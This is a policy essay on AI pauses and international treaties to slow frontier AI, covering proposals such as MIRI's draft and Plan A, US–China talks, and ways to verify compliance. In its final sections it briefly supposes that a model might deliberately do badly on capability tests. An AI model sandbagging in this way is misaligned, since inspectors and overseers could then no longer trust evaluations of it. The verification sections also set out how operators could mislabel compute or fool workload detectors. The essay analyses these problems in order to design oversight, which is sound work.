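The policy writer Anton Leicht argues against pauses even for people who mainly want to prevent a catastrophe. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026), he calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. He gave his reasons in an earlier essay, which *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* summarises and disputes. He thinks the present situation is unusually favourable because several companies are competing, democracies control the supply chain for chips, and there isn't a large stock of unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump.

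Leicht doubts this would survive a pause. Investors might leave, developers would shrink, and some of the chips would go to other uses. But people would still know that advanced AI was possible, and governments or secretive groups might look for other ways to build it. The next attempt might start outside America and depend less on a supply chain that democracies control. He also expects politicians to adopt a poor version of a pause, covering only one country and leaving out export controls or limits on internal use.

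*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that a pause is meant to buy time to improve the situation, and that alignment is still unsolved. It adds that competition between companies also drives the race, and that who controls the chips matters little if the winner can't control the AI. The post predicts that US national security officials would oppose a pause that covered only the United States, and that the president would veto it or seek an international one. Leicht finds this prediction far too specific, because it requires officials to be strong enough to delay a popular pause for months or years but not strong or interested enough to stop it.

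A commenter pointed out that a bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt data centre construction already includes export controls. That weakens Leicht's claim that a popular pause would leave them out, though the clause might not survive negotiations in Congress.

Leicht's argument about investors applies mainly to a pause that stops most of the business. If companies stopped only using AI for AI research, they could still sell their existing models and would have good reason to keep their chips and staff. A halt to all training, or one with no clear end, would be much more likely to have the effects he fears.

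Leicht takes pacing more seriously than a pause, and distinguishes three kinds of pacing. Input limits reduce the resources, such as computing power, that go into AI development. Safety gates require a company to meet a standard before it continues. Speed limits cap progress over a given period. He would combine all three in sequence, although he thinks input limits are fairly easy to game. He also expects American politicians to want a slowdown soon, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a better option, he expects them to choose something crude, such as shutting down a lab.

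Leicht's earlier plan for people worried about catastrophe was transparency, outside audits and then narrow measures for any remaining problems. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* asks what should happen if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous to continue. Safety gates provide an answer, because a company that fails has to wait. If no company could pass, the gates would amount to the pause that Leicht wants to avoid.

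## What an international agreement would contain

A pause in one country can't stop a developer in another, so people who want a long pause usually want a treaty too. No government has proposed a treaty to halt frontier AI, but several people and groups outside government have described what one could contain.

The most complete design is a 15-article draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains each article and gives precedents, mostly from arms control. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, presents its recommendations as a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030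 to 2040. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) has a much shorter treaty proposal.

The last step of Amodei's September plan, coordination with authoritarian governments, is less definite. He wants governments to take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance, and he doesn't insist that the steps happen in order.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | PauseAI | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and China | United States and China | All UN members | Democracies, then authoritarian states if possible |
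| What it limits | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Secret frontier research and untracked chips, with a pause in the mid-2030s | Training beyond GPT-4's level | The speed of AI progress |
| What stays allowed | Existing models, small training runs and specialised AI | Frontier development in the open | Specialised AI and approved general models | Training and research at a slower pace |
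| Who runs it | A two-country council and a technical body | A joint US–China regulator | An agency like the one for nuclear energy | Governments, helped by evaluators inside companies |
| Other countries | No AI chips unless they join | Several reach similar levels of AI | All are members | Democracies can start without the rest |
| What ends the limits | Years of success in alignment research, among other conditions | Alignment research during the pause | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | Evaluators confirm that companies took enough time on safety |

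### Who has to join first

MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect the two governments to have enough influence to bring nearly every other country into the agreement.

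PauseAI wants every UN member to sign. That is fairer, but if the treaty couldn't take effect until all of them had signed, any one country could block it. Even the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with 191 parties, never included India, Pakistan or Israel.

Taiwan is a special problem because its leading chipmaker produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, but Taiwan isn't a UN member and China claims it as its territory. MIRI's draft suggests copying Taiwan's existing arrangement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a separate agreement.

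### What members would give up

MIRI's draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. For models that existed before the agreement, the ban on further training starts at 10^23.

These limits are strict enough that the draft would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. California's safety law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26.

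The draft also requires owners to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility. One H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would take a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24. A few people could therefore train a banned model on unmonitored chips, but only very slowly.

That protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 operations could match today's run of 10^24 after a little over four years. If automated research made training 27 times more efficient each year, as Anthropic's threshold for a doubled rate of progress could require, the same change would take only 17 months.

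This is why the draft restricts research as well as computing power. A technical body would decide which research that could lead towards superintelligence to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned work. Scher and colleagues say they aren't happy about restricting research, but think limits on chips would fail without these restrictions. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

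PauseAI proposes to stop any training run that uses more than 10^25 operations or produces a model with more than 10^12 parameters (weights), unless the developers can guarantee safety. The rule would also cover any model its developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, which now includes essentially every new frontier model.

Plan A relies more on openness. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the data centres that train frontier models would publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while those serving customers stayed private. Other researchers could then spot dangerous practices, and no project could build a large secret lead. Every member would also have better methods to use if the deal collapsed.

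### What happens to a system that can already do AI research

MIRI designed its draft agreement to stop development before AI could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can do this, an agreement has to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, because the model could find more efficient methods that make up for the limits on hardware. In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. The changes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 make that much harder to believe.

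The draft's research ban would presumably cover banned research done by a model, since it prohibits the activity no matter who carries it out. But a company could keep running existing models for customers, and inspectors would have to distinguish that work from banned research. If the technical body can't confirm that chips are doing only permitted work, the draft requires the chips' owners to switch them off. An agreement signed today might therefore shut down far more of the AI industry than the same text would have in 2025.

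Plan A would let AI systems that can do AI research keep operating. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes rapid growth under joint monitoring in the early 2030s, then a pause for alignment research once models match human geniuses. That pause would come much later than one triggered by the ability to do AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that letting AI improve itself as fast as possible would be dangerous and would also be a power grab by whoever controlled it. Plan A tries to prevent that by slowing the process and making it visible.

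Under PauseAI's treaty, an international agency would approve deployments after testing for dangerous capabilities. The list of capabilities could change over time, so the agency could add AI research to it. The treaty would also have to count a company's internal use as deployment, which PauseAI's text doesn't do.

Governments could also write Amodei's 60- to 90-day waiting period into an agreement. They might find it easier to accept than a ban, but each country would need to know when the other's developers had finished training a model.

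### Who would run the agreement and how it would end

In MIRI's draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. The council appoints a director-general to run the technical body. The director-general can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand closer monitoring, make the member give up hardware, or call for sanctions. But because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

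The draft therefore lets any member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Possible actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing a data centre. The other members agree not to retaliate if the action was necessary and proportionate. The threat of such action might deter a weak country, but it's hard to imagine the United States or China accepting an attack on its territory because of a treaty clause.

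Plan A proposes a way to remove the benefit of cheating without starting a war. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the chips that the other had added since signing, either with remote kill switches or by attacking data centres that the other had built in a third country. In one example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. Building abroad avoids an attack on either power's home territory, but the host countries might object. Kill switches would also be an obvious target for hackers.

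A country could leave MIRI's agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits after alignment researchers have solved problems for years and agree on which methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. They think this could take decades. PauseAI accepts that the limits might never be lifted, because alignment may be impossible.

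### Whether one country should pause before the talks

Lifland wants the United States to pause first, as a signal to China, and then seek a deal like Plan A or MIRI's agreement. Kokotajlo has moved toward a similar view, and told Lawfare that he may regret writing Plan A so that almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks strong domestic rules are politically easier to get, and that China would be more likely to join a system the United States was already using.

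Whether a pause works as a signal depends on how likely a government that wasn't serious would be to do the same thing. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 30% chance that the United States would keep an agreement. A serious American government would pause first with a probability of 60%, and an insincere one with a probability of 10%. After seeing a pause, the Chinese leaders should raise their estimate to

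(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

In the earlier game where racing ahead alone is worth 2 points, a player should stop if the other is more than 50% likely to stop. The pause would therefore be enough to change China's decision. But if the pause required so little sacrifice that an insincere government would do it 40% of the time, China's estimate would rise only to 39%. A law that halted research use at every American company would be a much stronger signal than one company delaying a training run by six weeks.

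The usual objection to the United States pausing first is that China would then have less reason to offer anything in return. During the Cold War, countries sometimes reciprocated this kind of restraint and sometimes didn't. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, which helped bring about the 1972 treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

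Kennedy's version seems the best to copy because he made his promise conditional on what others did. The United States could halt research use for three months and renew the halt only if talks were making progress. If its lead is 6 to 12 months, the first three months would risk a quarter to half of that lead. PauseAI also thinks countries should start now, but doesn't expect any of them to continue alone for long.

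### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Chinese and American officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the delegations were mismatched, with the United States sending technical experts and China sending political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new round of talks, describes this as still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

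In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying the two countries should work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI".

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Both describe the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither passage mentions slowing development.

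A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. It wouldn't reveal that a company had automated its research unless the two sides agreed to treat that as an incident. Public statements as of mid-November didn't say who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

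*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the US-China dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. A source told ThePrint that the US government was also worried about a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and wanted to raise the alleged copying of American models through distillation.

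Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

China's official position is to keep developing AI under human control. Xi repeated this in Washington, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). A national safety framework China published in 2025 lists loss of control as a risk, but none of these Chinese statements calls for a slowdown. Asia Times (2026) reports that China has also been building its own group of partners and signed up 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

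The United Nations has created two bodies on non-military AI, but neither can limit AI development. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence and write an annual report without prescribing policy. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

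Government AI safety institutes have had an international network since November 2024. Its members, which include the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan, test models together and compare methods, and the network's new name emphasises measurement and evaluation. This work could help countries agree on how to measure a model's ability to do AI research. But the network has no power over companies, and China isn't a member.

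MIRI's draft describes a possible path from talks to a treaty. Governments would first issue joint declarations and keep track of chips, then set up secure communications and warn each other about large training runs. They would agree on limits only after these steps. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to a hotline but had not announced a system for warning each other about training runs.

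### Distrust and the division of gains

Arms control often rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and one speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) describes the talks the same way. In MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China each check compliance themselves, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both.

Military data centres make verification harder. The draft would give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated monitoring there. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair. The arrangement would also leave weaker checks where a government would be most likely to run a secret project.

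Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks deciding who benefits is a bigger obstacle than verification, and one that even perfect verification wouldn't remove. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which the US may refuse. China would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment.

Whether the United States and China can reach a deal depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose the winner of the race gets 100 points, and a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing. The United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, while China puts its own chance at 50%. If both think racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the United States expects 64 points from racing and China expects 40. These add up to 104, so no division of 100 points would give both sides as much as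 they expect from racing. If both thought the risk was 30%, they would expect 56 and 35, which add up to 91, so a deal could leave both better off.

Better evidence about the danger could therefore make an agreement possible even if the two governments still disagreed about who would win. Some Chinese experts favor smaller steps for now. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in AI Safety China's *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends joint exercises, shared terminology and technical exchanges on testing.

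### Countries that stay out

The more countries stop, the more a country outside the agreement could gain by continuing. To address this, MIRI proposes that members sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment only to one another. This could work because few companies make these products. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer similarly restricted trade with non-members, and every UN member state eventually joined.

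A country that already has chips is harder to persuade. With 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed, it could complete a training run of 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's limit, in about a month. Members could impose sanctions, but sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

The legal case for using force is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Training a model isn't normally an armed attack, and a country that never signed the agreement hasn't consented to attacks on its data centres.

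### Power in the hands of the enforcer

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could change the whole agreement without a vote by the other members, and would control who could buy chips and what research was legal. Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because between one and ten people at a private company might end up controlling superintelligence. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow powers, transparency and controls shared between countries. They would also allow the council to grow.

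That is a good reply to someone who prefers the present race, but it doesn't explain why India or Brazil should accept rules that two other countries can rewrite. A larger council would be fairer, but it would struggle to act quickly if every new member also had a veto. One compromise would let the two founders tighten limits in an emergency but require a wider vote to loosen them or authorise force.

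Plan A would spread comparable AI across several companies and countries so that no single project could dominate. This would reduce the danger of one all-powerful enforcer, but more developers would have to keep their systems secure, and a complete halt would require more governments to agree.

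## How compliance with a pause could be checked

A company or country that stops using AI for AI research will want to know whether its rivals have stopped too. Inspectors would need to find out which AI chips exist, where they are, what they are running, and whether that work makes AI models more capable. They could learn much of this by counting and measuring. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things that people can verify now or in the near future.

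Judging whether a job makes models more capable is much harder. Suppose three people each have a model write and test code for training a small neural network. One is a customer building a medical product, one is a safety researcher studying why models cheat, and one wants a better training method for the next frontier model. All three jobs could use the same chips and amount of power, and the code might look almost identical. An inspector would have to find out what each person did with the results.

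### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies regularly report how they use their chips. They call these reports verified compute allocation disclosures, and producing one takes five steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on what kind of chip. For research jobs it also keeps the code and data. If an AI agent starts further jobs, the log links them to the original one.
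2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable.
3. The company converts all its chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and estimates how much computing power sat idle.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.
5. The company publishes them, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.

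The conversion in the third step can change the result a lot. Suppose a company serves customers on 10,000 H100s and does research on 10,000 newer chips that are each four times as fast. Research then uses half the chip-hours but 80% of the computing power. If the company counted each newer chip as only three H100s, it could report 75%. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to publish their conversion rates.

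A company could distort the report much more by mislabelling jobs or leaving them out. The table shows how each trick would change Larsen and Dean's example of an honest disclosure.

| Use of computing power | Honest report | A quarter of capability research relabelled as safety research | Half of capability research left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 48% | 47% |
| Customer conversations later used in training | 2% | 2% | 3% |
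| Other customer service | 19% | 19% | 28% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 20% | 6% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 10% |

Both tricks reduce the reported share of computing power used for capability work from 66% to 50%. Leaving jobs out is less effective because it also shrinks the reported total. To get down to 15%, the cap that Larsen and Dean propose, the company would have to leave out 60% of its computing power. An auditor who had seen the company's chip orders and electricity bills would probably notice.

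A company that relabels capability research as harmless leaves no such gap in its accounts, but the 30 project descriptions might expose it. Suppose a tenth of the research labelled harmless is really capability research, and readers recognise one disguised project in five. A single report would then have a 45% chance of exposing the company. Half a year of fortnightly reports would almost certainly expose it, unless readers kept missing the same disguise.

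Larsen and Dean don't think this basic method would work against a company under real pressure to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than it reported.

Larsen and Dean worry most about two tricks, using outside computing power and mislabelling research, neither of which requires anyone to lie. A researcher might honestly believe, for example, that a project is mainly about safety. Larsen and Dean also want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry a penalty, such as financial reports, because executives would then have a strong reason to check the numbers themselves.

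Companies could already publish how much computing power they used to train each model, as Ritchie (2026) asks them to do in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. That would help outsiders track the growth of training runs, but it wouldn't show how much computing power went into experiments.

Limits on how companies use their models need detailed accounts of computing power too. Lifland writes that to enforce a waiting period before a new model is used for research, auditors would have to check that no internal job used the model. They would also have to check that the company wasn't doing the research through its own public product, through a competitor's model, or on chips the auditors didn't know about.

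### Checks between countries

An auditor inside an American company can rely on American courts if the company lies, but inspectors from a rival country can't, and they may learn secrets while they work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this conflict between transparency and security among the main challenges. The table compares the most common proposals.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | What it could expose | Ready now? |
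|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips exist and who owns them | Smuggled chips, and old ones that nobody declares | Purchases and expansion plans | Largely, for new chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether declared chips are present and switched on | Undeclared sites | Hardware, layout and security | Yes, if the host country allows it |
| Power and network measurements | Whether chips are training a model or running one | The purpose of the work | When and how heavily a company uses its chips | In early tests |
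| Mechanisms built into chips | Where a chip is, and whether it has permission to run | Older chips and skilled tampering | Chip locations, and perhaps a way for an enemy to disable them | No |
| Staff interviews | The purpose of a project | Lies, and work that the employee doesn't know about | Research methods and personal information | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Secret projects and false records | Small, loyal teams | Whatever the whistleblower reveals | Yes |

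A register of new chips is feasible because few companies are involved in making them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists Taiwan's leading chipmaker, only three companies that make the fast memory these chips need, and only one, in the Netherlands, that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

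Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think that investigators could trace many of the rest but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

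Smuggling also makes compliance harder to check. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, says that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $10 billion would buy about 320,000 H100s. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

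Satellites can help find large undeclared data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large, distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has cooling that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. If a government tried to hide its sites, investigators couldn't rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

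Inspectors could start visiting declared sites soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how they would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Surprise visits to suspicious sites are harder to arrange. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no country has ever used this right.

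Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests modeling rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A country could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Today, a secret frontier project would need rare experts, whose colleagues might notice if they disappeared from public research. But once AI can do most of the research, a project could need very few people, so there would be few who could report it.

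### Telling what the chips are doing

Inspectors may be able to tell training from ordinary use by measuring the current a chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor around the supply cable of a GPU, the usual kind of AI chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work, in which the chip was idle or running a model. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised it using one of five methods. When training alternated with permitted work, the detector flagged all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

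The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could reduce this number by looking for many chips that look suspicious at the same time, since large training runs use thousands at once. More seriously, if an operator secretly trained a model while inspectors recorded the "permitted" work, the detector could learn to classify training as normal.

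Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data, unlike chips in ordinary use, so inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips or monitor the traffic. This would be less effective against small experiments or newer training methods that need less communication.

Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared jobs and compare the results. If a company falsified the records of 10,000 jobs and inspectors reran one job in 1,000 at random, the chance that they picked none of the false ones would be about 0.005%. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof could in principle confirm that a calculation was correct without revealing the model or the data. Neither method covers work that the company never declared.

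Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two goals for these tools. Inference-only verification would show that chips are running only approved models, which could support a complete halt to training. Training verification would let some training continue and show that it stayed within agreed limits. Training verification is probably harder, but Lui warns against putting nearly all the effort into the inference-only approach.

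Inference-only verification also wouldn't catch a model doing AI research, such as designing a new training method, because the model is only running, not training. Inspectors would need to know what the model was working on. Scher suggests automatic classifiers that read prompts and answers and report only suspected AI research, so that inspectors wouldn't see everything else. Companies already use classifiers to detect other kinds of misuse, but a user could disguise the research, and a company would have to prove that the classifier covered every chip.

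Tools for verifying AI workloads are still in development. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed them in May at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), and Amodo, which builds such tools, describes pilot projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. David isn't an expert, but the argument seems right. Governments might therefore want to pay for this work before they agree on a pause.

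American, Chinese and other researchers have started to study the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks.

### Why hidden chips become more useful

If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the rate cited in MIRI's draft treaty, then after *t* years a hidden cluster of *N* chips can do what once took

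N × 3^t

chips. A cluster of 10,000 could therefore do the work of 30,000 after one year and 90,000 after two, even if its owner never bought another chip.

The threefold rate is an assumption, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Chips that a hidden cluster of 10,000 could match after two years | Time until 1,000 chips can do the work of 10,000 |
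|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 22,500 | 5 years 8 months |
| 2.5-fold | 62,500 | 2 years 6 months |
| 3-fold | 90,000 | 2 years 1 month |
| 10-fold | 1,000,000 | 1 year |

The last column is more worrying for inspectors because a site with 1,000 chips is much harder to find. A limit on the size of training runs would have to get stricter over time, and each reduction would force inspectors to look for smaller sites.

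A pause on research would slow these improvements. Scher guesses that if countries made frontier research a crime, total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. But a small secret group could still make progress. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available models, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. MIRI's draft treaty would let people own up to 16 H100s without monitoring.

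Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to test its ideas. If it tried to use a large monitored data centre, inspectors could review its training code for undeclared methods. This is one of Scher's more useful suggestions, because inspectors wouldn't have to find the secret laboratory. It wouldn't work against a government with a large hidden data centre.

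Growth in the supply of chips also makes a pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind. At the start of a pause, the rival would need 12 months of secret research to catch up. After two years of growth in its computing power, it would need less than six, leaving the leader much less time to discover the cheating and respond.

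Closer monitoring can make up for this, but it costs more. In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile to both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it means the agreement never starts. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures aren't forecasts. Still, Plan A includes a pause of about five years, and anyone who proposes one that long needs to explain how monitoring would keep up.

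### Models that anyone can download

A secret automated research project would need unmonitored chips and a model that is good enough at AI research. If such a model were open, meaning that anyone could download and run its weights, the project would need only the chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

The open model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing power to train as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. People who had already downloaded these models would keep their copies under any treaty, and could try to improve them on their own chips.

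A pause could still prevent the release of more capable open models. Scher thinks the open-source community's knowledge is perhaps several months behind the frontier. If open models are about as far behind, governments would have only that long after the first closed model reached the threshold to stop anyone from releasing a similar open model. They would need the cooperation of every country with a capable developer.

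Monitored chips could also be designed to run only models on an approved list. Scher compares this to the copy protection on films and games, which has a poor record. The list would also affect the academics, small companies and safety researchers who rely on open models because they can inspect and change them. This is a good reason to restrict only models that are good enough at AI research, but then someone would have to test every open model before its release.

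### Showing that a system isn't improving itself

Even complete records of every chip wouldn't show whether AI systems were improving themselves faster than an agreement allowed. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found no existing method to show that a training loop "is not self-improving past a threshold". Companies may have unpublished methods, but a rival government would have little reason to trust them.

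To show compliance, a company would have to prove that none of its AI systems is doing AI research. One successful experiment can show that an AI research loop improves a model, but a hundred failed ones don't show that no loop ever will. Burtsev also warned that fast progress isn't a reliable sign of such a loop.

A loop in which an AI system does AI research can be small. Chen and colleagues describe a system that ran the whole later stage of training for a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks, it proposed changes, started training runs, read the results and decided what to keep, with no human involved. It came eighth among about 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. Measuring power use probably wouldn't distinguish this work from ordinary training.

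Inspectors could test a company's models for improvements that its declared research doesn't explain. Scher recommends using the results to decide where to investigate further, not as proof. The tests would detect progress only after it had happened, and a model might deliberately do badly on them. An agreement that limits something inspectors can count, such as research computing power, therefore seems better than one that sets a maximum rate of self-improvement.

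### Which pauses inspectors could verify

| What the pause stops | Could inspectors verify it? |
|---|---|
| Public release of new models | Now, because customers and testers would notice a new product |
| All computing at declared data centres | Now, if inspectors can visit and see that the power is off |
| New large training runs, while existing models keep running | Later between rival countries, once tools can reliably tell training from ordinary use |
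| Research use of new models, or research above a share of computing power | Partly now within one country, if auditors have full access; later between rivals |
| All AI research by AI, including at small hidden sites | Perhaps never with high confidence |
| Self-improvement above a set rate | No method exists, and perhaps none ever will |

The two pauses that are easiest to check are a halt to public release and a shutdown of whole data centres. A halt to release would let internal research continue, while a shutdown would also take AI away from hospitals, businesses and safety researchers. The options in between are more useful, but checking them relies on tools that inspectors have not yet tried at full scale.

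A country can accept small violations by others, such as a few secret experiments, if verification is likely to reveal a serious project before it gains a dangerous lead. Detecting a project that early is a realistic aim for a pause of a year or two that covers nearly all large groups of chips. It gets harder the longer the pause lasts, particularly if open models become good enough to do the research. Governments could start a chip register now, before they agree on a pause, because every unrecorded sale adds to the chips that inspectors would later have to find.
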